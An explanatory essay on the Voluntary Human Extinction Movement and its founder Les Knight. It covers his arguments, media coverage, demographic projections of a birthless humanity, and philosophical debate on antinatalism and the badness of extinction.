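# The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) and pro-extinctionist thought

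## What is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement?

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT, pronounced "vehement") is an environmental movement whose adherents have given up having children and ask everyone else to do the same, so that humanity dies out gradually and the rest of life on Earth recovers. Les U. Knight, a substitute teacher in Portland, Oregon, named the movement and launched it in January 1991 with an eight-page newsletter. The first issue of *These EXIT Times* (1991) already contains most of the positions Knight was still defending three decades later.

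Parents can join. In that issue, a couple with six children asked Knight whether they were too late. "Naturally" they could join, he replied, because being VHEMT "has nothing to do with the past". They would have no more children, and would not press the six they had for grandchildren. Knight explained the motto, "May we live long and die out", word by word. "May" expresses a wish rather than a command. "We" means all people, "not just them". He linked "long" to good health and "die" to dignity in dying, which "happens to us no matter what we do".

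The encyclopaedia entry *Voluntary Human Extinction Movement* divides the movement's adherents into Supporters and Volunteers. Supporters think the world has too many people and that births should stop until the population reaches a sustainable level. Volunteers want humanity to die out because they think any surviving population would eventually grow back to today's density. Knight, a Volunteer, told Fox News in 2001 that even "one breeding pair" would be too great a threat to the biosphere. The psychologist James Ormrod, who profiled the movement for an academic journal, likewise found that its most basic belief is that people should stop reproducing, and that some who consider themselves members do not want extinction.

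In moral philosophy, antinatalism is the view that having children is morally wrong, and pro-extinctionism is the view that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Volunteers are pro-extinctionists, but Supporters are not and would stop objecting to new births once the population was small enough. Many antinatalists have no connection with Knight and do not argue from ecology.

### How Knight came to the idea

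Knight grew up in Oregon, where he watched timber companies cut down the state's forests. The army drafted him during the Vietnam War but never sent him overseas. Afterwards he enrolled at Oregon College of Education and joined the local chapter of Zero Population Growth, an organisation that campaigned for smaller families. That convinced him not to have children, and in 1973, at 25, he had a vasectomy. "It was always because of the ecology," he told The New York Times in *Earth now has 8 billion humans. This man wishes there were none* (2022), the fullest press account of his life.

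Knight went from wanting fewer people to wanting none because he came to doubt that people could live harmlessly at any number. *Live long and die out* (Jarvis, 1994), an early portrait of the movement, quotes him as saying that he had traced the world's problems "back to a primary source: homo sapiens", and that conserving, recycling and eating low on the food chain would not cure them. He drew on deep ecology, a school of environmental thought in which other species matter for their own sake and not for their use to people. According to Jarvis, Knight reached his conclusion in his early twenties, before the vasectomy, but other biographical accounts put it in the late 1980s.

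The first newsletter includes a chart of the seven stages through which Knight supposed that people arrive at such a view: shock, denial, hopeful anger, hopeless anger, hopeless acceptance, hopeful acceptance and finally "vehemence". He placed misanthropy at the fourth stage, hopeless anger, which he meant people to move beyond. He wrote that people in that stage may consider human extinction for the first time, but usually "without love", and that they begin to find famines and epidemics tolerable.

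Knight denies having founded the movement. "I'm not the founder of VHEMT, I just gave it a name," he has said. Sylwester, who interviewed him at an environmental law conference in Eugene, Oregon, quotes him in *Don't Save the Humans* as saying that the movement "started independently in the minds of millions of people". His account fits the newsletter's definition, in which being VHEMT is "a state of mind" and a person joins by making the decision. Anyone who had made it before 1991 was therefore already a Volunteer, without having the word for it. But the denial is misleading about how the movement runs. Knight also told the Portland Mercury that there was no official founder, yet the paper found that he wrote and circulated the newsletter, oversaw the website, staffed the information booths and gave the interviews.

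### A movement without members

VHEMT has no officers, funds or membership list. In 1991, Knight wrote that a corporation set up to house a philosophy risks "becoming self-serving" and puts its energy into meetings, power struggles, legal fees and tax forms. He argued that the idea would need no organisation if it had support, and ought to disappear if it had none. He designed the newsletter for photocopying and waived restrictions on what he called its "reproductive rights".

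The website, which Knight created in 1996, brought the movement a much larger audience. By 2022 volunteers had translated it into about 30 languages. It mixes arguments against procreation and for adoption with quotations from Schopenhauer and cartoons by the artist Nina Paley. A 2021 snapshot of the site, *The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement*, also includes short films, a page of Knight's replies to visitors who agree or disagree with him, and a licence that lets anyone reuse most of the material. For some readers, the site mainly provided company. Mario Buenfil, a water engineer in Mexico City who had been involved for 20 years, told The New York Times that a person with this philosophy usually "feels alone".

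Nobody knows how many such people there are. Daniel Metz of Willamette University in Oregon put the newsletter's mailing list at just under 400 subscribers in 1995. In 2001 Fox News reported about 230 subscribers, whom it described as served by the website. The two figures may not count the same thing, and by 2001 people could read everything online without subscribing, so the lower number doesn't necessarily show a decline. Knight speaks of "millions of people", but he counts everyone who agrees with him, whether or not they have heard of VHEMT, and nobody can check that figure. The subscriber counts show only that very few people signed up.

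In a 1995 survey of adherents, which the political scientist Richard Ellis published in 1998, most respondents felt strongly that they had a moral duty towards the Earth, doubted that politics could stop environmental damage, and said they would give up some of their own rights for the cause. These attitudes were most common among those who strongly believed that civilisation was heading for collapse. The survey also found that 36% either considered themselves members of Earth First!, a radical environmental group known for direct action, or had donated to it in the previous five years. This is a broad measure of affiliation, since a single donation was enough. Because the movement has no membership list, the survey could reach only people who had made themselves known in some way, so its results describe a committed core and are little guide to the millions of people Knight refers to.

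VHEMT's tie to Earth First! extended to publishing. *These EXIT Times, Special Earth First! Journal Edition* (Knight, 2000) was a four-page insert for the group's journal that included poetry, "earth saver tips" and a vasectomy rap.

### Rules of conduct

The movement does not plan to kill anyone, and Knight said so in a "legal & moral disclaimer" on the second page of the first newsletter. He wrote that *These EXIT Times* was not and had never been a supporter of "involuntary extinction", and that anyone who tried to end humanity by other than voluntary means had no connection with it. The same page carried a joke scale of environmental conviction, running from the view that people should look after the planet as they would a valuable tool down to the view that humans deserve a horrible illness from outer space. Readers were to go down the scale until they disagreed and then back up one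 step. Knight's own position, that the species should be phased out, was third from the bottom, just above painless extermination.

Elsewhere in the issue he ruled out particular methods, usually on both moral and practical grounds. He wrote that "killing people is immoral" and should never count as a way to improve life on Earth, and that war does not work anyway because it encourages both winners and losers to repopulate. He calculated that a disease would have to kill an additional 260,000 people every day just to hold the population level, since about 405,000 people were born and 145,000 died on an average day in 1990. When asked why adherents did not commit suicide, he answered that "death comes soon enough" and that a person can do more good alive.

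The moral objection to killing matters more here than the practical one, because it would still hold if somebody found an effective method. Knight's advice on what else Volunteers might do fits the moral objection. He recommended donating blood, reducing infant mortality and easing world hunger, and noted that health care, education and a better status for women also tend to lower birth rates.

VHEMT also rejects coercion and supports neither forced abortion nor forced sterilisation. Knight puts reproductive freedom before any appeal to stop having children. He told Sylwester that hundreds of millions of couples want no more children but lack adequate contraception, and that "it doesn't do any good to promote non-breeding" to people who have no means of avoiding pregnancy. He calls denying people that choice "reproductive fascism". In the 1991 newsletter, he aimed much of the practical advice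 at men, urging them to take over responsibility for contraception and have vasectomies.

Knight has said for decades that the chances of everyone volunteering are "slim and none", but that the decision not to have children is right regardless. He also claims a smaller benefit from raising the subject. He told Sylwester that people shrug at the loss of one kind of skunk, but that the thought of *Homo sapiens* going extinct may help them see what extinction means for other species.

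### From curiosity to culture war

Most people have learned of Knight's ideas through journalists, who have tended to like him more than his message. In *The Independent* in 1994, Jarvis introduced VHEMT as "the pressure group to end all pressure groups" and let Knight answer the obvious objections. Knight said that the desire for children is "cultural conditioning" and that people could direct it into gardening or caring for the old. On art and science, he said that Shakespeare's plays and Einstein's work "can't hold a candle to a tiger". *The Economist* was more critical in a 1998 Christmas essay, "Sui genocide", which dismissed his argument from scarce resources as "Malthusian bosh", after Thomas Malthus, the economist who held that population tends to outrun the food supply. The essay argued that compassion for the planet need not lead to a wish for human extinction.

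In 2001, Fox News placed VHEMT between mainstream population groups and the Church of Euthanasia, a group of about 300 members that offered suicide tips. It also quoted Joseph Zwilling, spokesman for the Catholic Archdiocese of New York, who called it "absurd to suggest that the world would be better off without the human race". In 2005, Tucker Carlson interviewed Knight on MSNBC and told him that he held "the sickest" of beliefs, then that he was one of the cheeriest people ever to appear on the programme.

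The New York Times profile appeared in November 2022, about a week after the world's population passed eight billion. Its reporter, Cara Buckley, described Knight as a gentle man who picked up litter on Sunday mornings and reminded her of the children's television host Fred Rogers. She also included people who thought him wrong or unhelpful, such as a United Nations demographer who blamed consumption for the climate crisis. John Seager, president of Population Connection, likened VHEMT to a sideshow. His organisation was formerly called Zero Population Growth, which Knight had joined as a student.

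Conservative media reacted mostly to the profile's warmth. Fox News led with the comparison to Rogers and noted that the profile had come out for Thanksgiving, a family holiday. It reported that Knight opposes mass murder, forced birth control and suicide, but illustrated the story with a picture of a man dressed as Thanos, the film villain who exterminates half of all life. It also listed journalists who had found an environmental upside to the coronavirus pandemic. Writing for an anti-abortion organisation, Bradley Mattes objected instead, in *Voluntary Human Extinction* (2023), that abortion was central to the movement's plan and that the world in fact faced a population implosion.

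Elon Musk then used the idea as a label for his political opponents. On Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2023, he said he had bought Twitter because "extinctionists" were using it to spread a "death cult", according to NBC DFW's *Elon Musk told Joe Rogan he bought Twitter* (2023). He also said a man had "literally said" that there were eight billion people in the world and it would be better if there were none. The Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) identified the man as Knight. The supposed quotation is not among Knight's remarks in the *Times* profile, though it closely follows the headline. In June 2024, Musk described a fight "between expansionist and extinctionist philosophies" and attributed the extinctionist philosophy to extreme environmentalists who see humans as a plague (Proto Thema, 2024).

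Musk returned to the theme on December 1, 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast that the journalist Liel Leibovitz hosts for Tablet Studios. He said that some people have an "extinctionist mindset", which is sometimes hidden and sometimes quite open. He mentioned a community that holds this view and its leader, who had been on the front page of *The New York Times*, and repeated the line about eight billion people almost word for word. He responded that the universe is more interesting with humans in it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA called the community secret in its headline, *Маск розповів про таємну спільноту, яка бажає вимирання людства* (2026).

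Musk named nobody. Yulia Savenko (2026), in *Маск заговорил о сторонниках исчезновения человечества, кого он мог иметь в виду*, reviewed the full interview for a Russian site and found nothing about the group's size, structure or activities. She thought the 2022 profile of Knight was a possible source for the remark but not enough to identify him. The near-identical wording from 2023 makes the case for Knight much stronger, but it is still an inference. The description "secret community" fits Knight poorly, since he has spent more than thirty years handing out bumper stickers that read "Thank you for not breeding".

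## Does VHEMT's argument for dying out succeed?

Knight has never set out his case formally, but the same steps recur in his writing and interviews:

1. Humans are driving other species to extinction.
2. Those species have value of their own, apart from any use to people.
3. A smaller human population could grow back and repeat the damage.
4. A person who has no children, or no more children, wrongs nobody.
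5. Everyone should therefore stop having children, until no humans remain.

For the first step, Knight told Sylwester that people are causing extinctions at a rate unseen in 65 million years, and that human extinction would prevent the loss of millions of other species. His figure was "millions, probably billions" in VHEMT's 1991 newsletter and hundreds of thousands in a 2020 essay for The Guardian, which TheBlaze's *Climate activist calls for the extinction of the human race* (2020) quotes at length. Any of these numbers would be enough for the argument. For the second step, he asked Sylwester why environmentalists defend wildlife for their children's sake and not "for wildlife's sake".

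He makes the third step with his remark about "one breeding pair", and the fourth by asking in the newsletter why anyone would oppose a movement "which harms no one and benefits everyone". He stated the conclusion most bluntly in the Portland Mercury's *Thank You for Not Breeding* (2018), saying that nobody anywhere can justify intentionally creating one more human.

The conclusion doesn't follow without further premises. If having no children wrongs nobody, then people may stop having them, but showing that they should stop requires the premise that people ought to give up having children when doing so protects enough other life. Knight must also assume that the end of humanity would not be a comparable loss, which many philosophers deny. The third step is needed only to argue for extinction. One fewer person means less pressure on other species whether or not anyone else stops having children,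 so Supporters can accept the other steps and argue only for a smaller population.

Knight's reasons have shifted. In the 2020 essay he wrote that he began as a deep ecologist who cared more about the ecosphere than about human needs, and later became more concerned about the new humans themselves. He compared having a child today to "selling berths on a sinking ship". This second argument works even for readers who do not care about other species, but it depends on children facing bad conditions. Knight expects life to improve as the population falls, so the argument weakens with every generation that takes his advice. He also does not think that life is always a harm. When the Portland Mercury's reporter asked whether he was an antinatalist, he answered that he liked his life too much. Concern for new humans could therefore support a long pause in births, but his case for extinction still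 rests on the ecological steps.

### The arithmetic of dying out

If births stopped everywhere at once, the last people would die within about 120 years, roughly the length of the longest documented human life. In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) projected this decline using the world's population by five-year age group in 2019 and 2024. They calculated the share of each age group that survived into the next. For example, about 80% of people aged 70 to 74 in 2019 were still alive five years later. They then applied these ratios repeatedly, assuming no births after 2024.

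| Year | People alive | Youngest age |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion | newborn |
| 2044 | 6.54 billion | about 20 |
| 2064 | 4.52 billion | about 40 |
| 2084 | 2.29 billion | about 60 |
| 2104 | 484 million | about 80 |
| 2124 | 28 million | about 100 |
| 2134 | 0 | |

The figures in the last rows are probably too high. The method treats everyone over 85 as one group, which exaggerates how long the very old survive, and Swanson and Tayman end the series by assuming that nobody lives past 110. They also hold death rates constant, although today's hospitals could hardly keep running without young workers.

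Extinction would take much longer if every couple had one child. Each generation would be half the size of the one before, so after *n* generations 8 billion people would become 8 billion ÷ 2ⁿ. Estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself range from about 150 people to about 40,000. The population would drop below 40,000 after 18 generations (to about 30,500) and below 150 after 26 (to about 119). At 25 to 30 years per generation, reaching these thresholds would take between 450 and 780 years. This calculation assumes that everyone finds a partner, that every couple has exactly one child and that every child grows up to do the same. It also treats the 8 billion as a single generation, but several generations are alive at once, so the real decline would start later.

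The two routes also differ in how long people would have to change their minds. With no births, the decision becomes irreversible after about 50 years, when the youngest women pass childbearing age. On the one-child route, people could go back to having two children at any time for centuries. A billion people would remain after three generations, so Volunteers and Supporters could follow the same policy for most of a century before their goals required different ones.

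### Is the problem one of numbers?

*The Economist* called Knight's thinking Malthusian, and the sociologist Frank Furedi classes VHEMT the same way. An essay in the magazine *Compact* develops this criticism, arguing that sanitation, vaccines and high-yield crops made eight billion lives possible, and that new technology and public policy dealt with the ozone hole, acid rain and lead pollution without any limit on growth.

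Knight invites this criticism because VHEMT's home page promises relief from "crowded conditions and resource shortages" as well as a healthier biosphere. A long record of rising harvests counts against the first promise, but not against the claim about other species, since farmers may feed ten billion people by clearing the land where other animals live.

In *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, the philosopher Cafaro (2026) makes the ecological claim without predicting famine. He defines the world as overpopulated if three conditions hold: people are degrading essential ecosystems in ways that could seriously harm present and future generations, or are threatening a mass extinction; the size of the human population is part of the cause; and a smaller population would make the harm significantly easier to avoid. He uses the standard formula I = P × A × T, in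 which environmental impact is population times affluence per person times the damage done by technology. Halving the population doesn't reduce impact if affluence per person doubles, and cleaner technology can allow for more people without more damage. Cafaro still thinks population is the most promising of the three factors to reduce, because governments everywhere want more affluence, technology has raised total resource use for 250 years, and birth rates have fallen almost everywhere.

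Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) describes a study of more than two centuries of population data, which found that humanity has already exceeded what the Earth can sustainably support. The researchers still see hope in slower growth. Like Cafaro's work, the study supports a smaller population but gives no reason to prefer extinction.

The Compact essay also attacks the first two steps on the grounds that extinction is normal. Oxygen from early bacteria wiped out much of the life of its time and made multicellular life possible. Knight anticipated the point in 1991 and replied that the present rate should alarm people. He could have added that natural extinctions don't excuse causing one, just as natural deaths don't excuse killing. But the geological record does undercut his talk of saving the planet. Population Action International,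 which campaigns for a smaller population, notes that the Earth has recovered from mass extinctions before, though recovery takes at least five million years. VHEMT carries this extract on *Articles*, its page of press coverage with Knight's comments. Humans endanger the species alive now, but life itself would outlast them.

Population growth is coming to an end without VHEMT. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reproduces the UN's 2024 projection that the population will rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Our World in Data's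 *Which countries have already passed peak population* reports from UN figures that 64 countries and territories had passed their peak by 2026.

The Chinese outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) reports that the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author forecast an earlier peak, of about 9 billion people in 2056. It also reports their estimate that world fertility may fall below replacement in 2026 for the first time in history. Replacement is the number of children per woman that keeps a population's size steady, about 2.1 where few children die. Cafaro warns against taking too much comfort from such forecasts. The world still adds some 70 million people a year, and a population that has stopped growing may still be far too large for other species.

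In 1991, Knight wrote that people would know Volunteers were having an effect when "our growth rate stops growing", perhaps as early as the beginning of the 21st century. But the growth rate had started falling long before VHEMT existed. It was about 2% a year in the 1960s and is about 1% now. Knight may have meant the number of people added each year. His figure of 260,000 a day for 1990 comes to about 95 million a year, well above today's 70 million, so on that reading his timing was roughly right. Either way, Volunteers are far too few to have caused the decline. Cafaro's explanation, that most people choose small families once they have contraception and the freedom to use it, accounts for all of it.

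### Would a smaller population be enough?

Alan Weisman, whose book *The World Without Us* imagines the Earth after people vanish, interviewed Knight and then made a milder proposal of one child per woman. Knight told Big Issue's *The next extinction event?* that one child is "twice as good as two", but that the population would take a while to start falling. He also credited China with having 400 million fewer people than it would otherwise have had, even though he calls coercion reproductive fascism.

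His main reply is that any survivors could multiply again, and the arithmetic supports this. One billion people would grow back to eight billion in about 105 years at the 2% annual growth of the 1960s, or in about 210 years at 1%. Leaving inbreeding aside, a single pair could have eight billion descendants after about 2,200 years of 1% growth.

That shows a relapse could happen, but the mere possibility is a weak reason to end the species. The argument needs some reason to think a relapse would happen, and recent evidence points the other way. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author examined more than 200 countries and territories and found fertility still trending downwards in 219 of them, with no clear sign of a lasting floor in any. Even a larger population would do today's damage only if it returned to today's habits. The journalist Sheldon Richman told CNN in 2007 that "people solve problems",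 and suggested that one of a Chicago couple's eight children might be the one who solved ours. "I bet Richman plays the lottery," Knight commented. That is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't refute Richman's general point that people can change how they live.

Another difficulty is that a humanity that could agree unanimously to have no children could presumably agree to have few. Knight's best available answer comes from the same 1998 *Economist* essay that dismissed his view of resources. It ends with a distant humanity freely choosing to stop having children, a decision that "need only be made once". Restraint, by contrast, has to hold in every generation. That difference is real, although "once" in practice means about 50 years of unbroken agreement. But in the essay, the consensus may take thousands of years or more to form, which would not help animals in danger now.

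### Could everyone stop?

Many critics accept much of Knight's reasoning but doubt that people will act on it. Mary Brune, an environmentalist who had a daughter, told the San Francisco Chronicle in 2005 that she understood the case against having children "rationally" but felt "a real primal need" for a child. Knight answers that the wish for children is learned. He told the Portland Mercury that lack of contraception, the stigma on abortion and a culture that measures women by their fertility push people into parenthood.

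The fall in birth rates partly supports him. By his own figures the average woman had five children in 1950, and biology has not changed since then. But a drop from five to about two shows that people will accept small families, and nearly everyone could still want one child. Social pressure also works in the other direction. The Compact essay cites a 2018 Gallup poll in which American adults gave 2.7 as the ideal number of children, about one more than American women have, and attributes the gap to the cost of raising children.

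None of this refutes Knight, who recommends not having children even though he doesn't expect everyone to agree, but it does change what he can claim for that choice. If others will keep having children whatever a Volunteer does, her decision spares the world one person's impact, and the value of a planet without people cannot be part of her reason.

In the 1991 newsletter, Knight gave his usual answers to questions that Volunteers often hear. One was whether, once the people who didn't want children had died off, everyone left would be having babies. "Ideas are not easily inherited," he answered, adding that people reach his view individually, whatever their ancestors believed.

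The strength of this reply depends on how closely children follow their parents in family size. Suppose half of all couples have four children and the other half have none, so that the population stays level. If children copy their parents exactly, every couple in the next generation has four and the population doubles. If their parents' example has no effect, half of them again have none and the population stays level. In reality, people from large families tend to have somewhat more children themselves, but the link is weak. Fernández-Villaverde also finds the current decline in birth rates in rich and poor countries, in conservative and liberal societies, and among people of different religions. That doesn't directly test whether children follow their parents, since differences between families can persist while every group's average falls.

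Knight is probably right over a generation or two, but his argument is weaker over the 18 to 26 generations of the one-child route, because each generation descends only from people who had children, and even a slight inherited tendency to have them adds up. Extinction also requires everyone to take part, so a single community that kept having large families would be enough to prevent it.

### Misanthropy and human worth

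The psychologist James Ormrod wrote in his 2011 profile of the movement that Knight "arguably abandons deep ecology in favor of straightforward misanthropy". He also faulted Knight for promoting extinction on the basis of its benefits to humans, in language borrowed from consumer society, and for failing to develop a consistent ideology.

There is some evidence for the first charge, misanthropy. Willamette Week's *Portland Man Atop Voluntary Human Extinction Group Explains His Philosophy* (2022) quotes Knight under its headline as saying, "We're not a good species." He has been gentler elsewhere, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that people aren't evil and that the damage is "just how we live", and describing himself to the Portland Mercury as a humanitarian and an environmentalist. Heather Stallman, a Volunteer who works in medicine, told the Mercury that she joined partly so that people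 could take better care of those already here. In any case, misanthropy would be a fault in Knight rather than in his premises, since someone who disliked people could still be right about what they do to other species.

Ormrod's complaint about consistency has more force. VHEMT can consistently promise benefits to humans, since one outcome can be good for both tigers and the last few tenants looking for a flat, but Knight's ranking of species is inconsistent. He told Jarvis that "the higher up the food chain, the less important the species", and a moment later put the tiger above Shakespeare. A tiger is at the top of its food chain, so by Knight's rule it should matter less than the deer it eats. He needs another account of why species matter, and he hasn't given one in the interviews. The second step of the argument can stand without his ranking, since Cafaro and many other philosophers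 hold on quite different grounds that wiping out species is wrong. Cafaro's own ground is that all life is good, including human life, which is hard to reconcile with phasing out any species.

The Archdiocese of New York's spokesman rejected VHEMT on the grounds that God made the world and everything in it, and that humanity is part of the plan. This may settle the matter for a believer, but it gives nobody else a reason to reject VHEMT. It also doesn't refute the first two steps of VHEMT's argument, since on this account God also made the species that people are destroying. The Compact essay makes a secular objection, arguing that humans have a dignity no other animal shares because they are the only creatures known to reason about right and wrong. If that is true, human extinction would be a much greater loss, but it doesn't follow that any particular couple must have a child.

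### The last generations

Knight expects the end to be pleasant. In the interview with Weisman, which Brian Bethune retold in Maclean's in 2007, he said that soon no small children would be dying, that within 21 years there would be no juvenile delinquency, and that the last humans could "enjoy their final sunsets peacefully". He told Big Issue that rents would fall and wages rise.

For the first two decades the projections roughly support him. In Swanson and Tayman's scenario without births, people aged 20 to 64 grow from 57% of the population to 81% by 2044, with no children to raise. But by 2075 almost half of everyone alive is over 65, and from 2089 everyone is. Swanson and Tayman think that with nobody to grow food or staff hospitals, humanity could effectively be gone by about 2089, some 45 years earlier than in the basic projection. Since that projection still has 2.29 billion people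 alive in 2084, such a collapse would kill an enormous number of people early. A sudden and universal end to births would therefore break VHEMT's promise to harm no one.

The antinatalist philosopher David Benatar suggests a "phased extinction" in which births taper off over several generations so that far fewer people live through the worst of it. If each couple had one child, births would decline in this way. Each generation would have to support twice as many elders as it had members, which would be hard but might be bearable, and the final breakdown would affect thousands of people instead of billions. Knight seems to expect a slow decline too, since his 1991 chart runs to the year 2300. But a gradual end requires some people to go on having children, and Knight holds that nobody can justify creating even one, so his rule is probably incompatible with the peaceful sunsets he imagines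 for the last humans.

Bethune called Knight's logic "as absurd as it's unassailable" and thought a childless humanity would lose the will to live, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. A novel is weak evidence, and the infertility in this one is involuntary. The philosopher Handfield discusses two more careful versions of the worry in *A good exit*. James Lenman compares facing extinction to discovering that one cannot have the children one had planned, because so many human projects need successors to continue them. Samuel Scheffler goes further and argues that much of what people do would stop mattering to them if they knew nobody would come after them.

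Handfield points out that some generation must face this loss, since the stars will eventually go out. Lenman concludes that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference when extinction happens. Handfield replies that delaying it benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, while those who take their place have no complaint about the delay, because without it they would never have lived. So each generation has a reason to postpone extinction, and the reason is most pressing for those closest to it.

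Choosing extinction might soften the loss for some people. A Volunteer who hopes above all for forests and tigers to return doesn't need human successors to fulfil that hope, and could face the end in good spirits. People who had devoted their lives to a science, a language or a church would lose much of the purpose of their work. The youngest would lose the most, and they would have been small children when their elders chose to stop having children.

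## How does VHEMT differ from other arguments for human extinction?

Even if the last generations died out as peacefully as Knight hopes, philosophers would still disagree about whether anything bad had happened, because "extinction" can mean either a process or its result. The philosopher Émile P. Torres calls the process Going Extinct and the resulting state Being Extinct. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) imagines two people who agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be bad. One is thinking only of the suffering and the about eight billion lives cut short, while the other is also thinking of all the people who would never be born.

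On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct, the process of dying out, involves suffering and early deaths. On a further-loss view, the loss of the future is also bad. Pro-extinctionists, including VHEMT's Volunteers, prefer Being Extinct, the state that follows. Torres imagines a catastrophe whose death toll climbs towards 100%. Nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, agrees that things get worse as more people die. When the last person dies, the badness levels off on an equivalence view, rises sharply on a further-loss view, and starts to fall on a pro-extinctionist view.

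Knight's proposal separates the three positions more clearly than a catastrophe does. Suppose everyone freely chooses to have no children and nobody suffers for it, leaving aside the hardships of a childless old age. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the outcome, a further-loss theorist would see a disaster, and a pro-extinctionist would see an improvement. Volunteers therefore have more to prove than equivalence theorists. Besides showing that the last generation harmed nobody, they need a reason to think the world is better afterwards.

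### The people who would never be born

The further-loss objection to universal childlessness is much older than VHEMT. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Utilitarians judge acts by the total happiness they produce, and this refusal would end human happiness for good. VHEMT's newsletter once printed the opposite view, that such a sacrifice could be "the greatest moral act that people could accomplish".

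Sidgwick based his verdict that human extinction would be a crime on the common belief that human happiness is worth more than the happiness of other species. Knight rejects that belief. If other animals stood to gain more happiness than people lost, Sidgwick's own reasoning would make extinction a duty.

He also used celibacy as an example of conduct that is acceptable because few people will imitate it, and he compared such conduct to one traveller crossing a bridge that would collapse under an army. He thought the urge to have children was strong enough to keep the population up. By his standard, a single Volunteer does nothing wrong, and even Knight's campaign is harmless as long as very few people follow it.

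Derek Parfit gave the modern version of the objection in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. If only deaths count, they are right, because with 8.2 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion and the second only 82 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants, while the second would destroy the whole human future.

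The astronomer Sagan (1983) had already put a number on that future in an essay on nuclear war. He supposed that humanity would last ten million years, which is typical of a successful species, that its population would stay level, and that people would live about 100 years:

10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life = 100,000 lifetimes in succession

100,000 lifetimes × 5 billion people alive at a time = 500 trillion people

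His total implies a figure of five billion, close to the world's population when he wrote. At today's population, the same calculation gives 820 trillion.

If Sagan's figure is right, eight billion deaths are less than 0.002% of the 500 trillion lives lost through extinction, so anyone who only adds up lost lives must think Knight's peaceful ending almost exactly as bad as killing everyone. Further-loss theorists can avoid this strange conclusion by treating killing as a separate wrong, or by giving much less weight to a life that never starts than to a life cut short. Knight could also use the same reasoning to argue for extinction, since ten million more years of humanity might mean ten million more years of damage to other species.

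Some further-loss arguments would apply even if very few people were to live in the future. Mantella (2026), in a critical essay on Torres's history of the subject, also reviews arguments from humanity's unfinished business, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe or world peace, and from its cosmic significance. The argument from cosmic significance is that humans are the only beings known to act for moral reasons, so morality itself might vanish with them.

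Equivalence theorists reply that a loss must be a loss to somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that nothing bad happens if people voluntarily stop having children, and that we therefore have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that only the last two count, because people who never exist cannot reject a principle, and only pain, death and trauma give existing people grounds for complaint.

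Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to this treatment of merely possible people, which they also find in the work of the philosopher Johann Frick. The dispute is hard to settle because each position has an unattractive implication. If possible people have claims, couples who stop at two children may be wronging a third, but if possible people have none, it is hard to explain why the early end of a happy and flourishing species would be at all regrettable.

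The equivalence reply is of limited use to VHEMT because it also applies to animals. Most of the tigers that would live in a world without people do not exist yet, and if people lose nothing by never being born, tigers arguably gain nothing by being born. Knight can answer that species matter in themselves, apart from the interests of individual animals. But a further-loss theorist can then claim the same for human civilisation, and the argument returns to whether other species or human civilisation is worth more.

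### Reasons for preferring a world without people

VHEMT's website quotes Schopenhauer, although his reasoning was very different from Knight's. Schopenhauer thought that living things swing endlessly between need and boredom, and that it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. This is philosophical pessimism, the view that existence is inherently worse than non-existence. He never explicitly called for human extinction, but two later German pessimists did. One of them, Philipp Mainländer, recommended that everyone refuse to have children, and also accepted suicide for people who could not bear to live.

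Eduard von Hartmann wanted to end all life in the universe, but admitted that he had no idea how. He urged people to keep developing science and civilisation until somebody discovered a way. VHEMT's programme is nearly the reverse, because Knight wants less industry and more wildlife.

David Benatar's argument is the most influential today. He compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing:

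| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present: bad | absent: good |
| Pleasure | present: good | absent: not bad |

Benatar thinks pain and pleasure are asymmetrical. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better than existing when it comes to pain, and no worse when it comes to pleasure. On this view, being born is always a harm, even for someone whose life is blissful apart from a single pinprick.

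Critics often argue that Benatar's table is asymmetrical only because he judges missing pain and missing pleasure by different standards. If he is judging how good the world is, regardless of whether anyone benefits, then missing pleasure should count against an empty world just as missing pain counts for it. If he is judging what is good for the person, then missing pain does not benefit someone who never exists.

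Benatar defends the asymmetry on the grounds that it explains why most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony, but not wrong to leave a happy child uncreated. Narveson's approach explains this just as well, because the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, whereas nobody would exist to complain if the happy child were never created. We can therefore accept the ordinary judgement about the two children without concluding that nobody should be born.

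Benatar also has an argument that does not depend on the table. He thinks people overrate their own lives and overlook how much time they spend hungry, thirsty, tired, too hot or too cold. He may be right, but it is much easier to show that people exaggerate how well their lives go than to show that most lives are not worth living.

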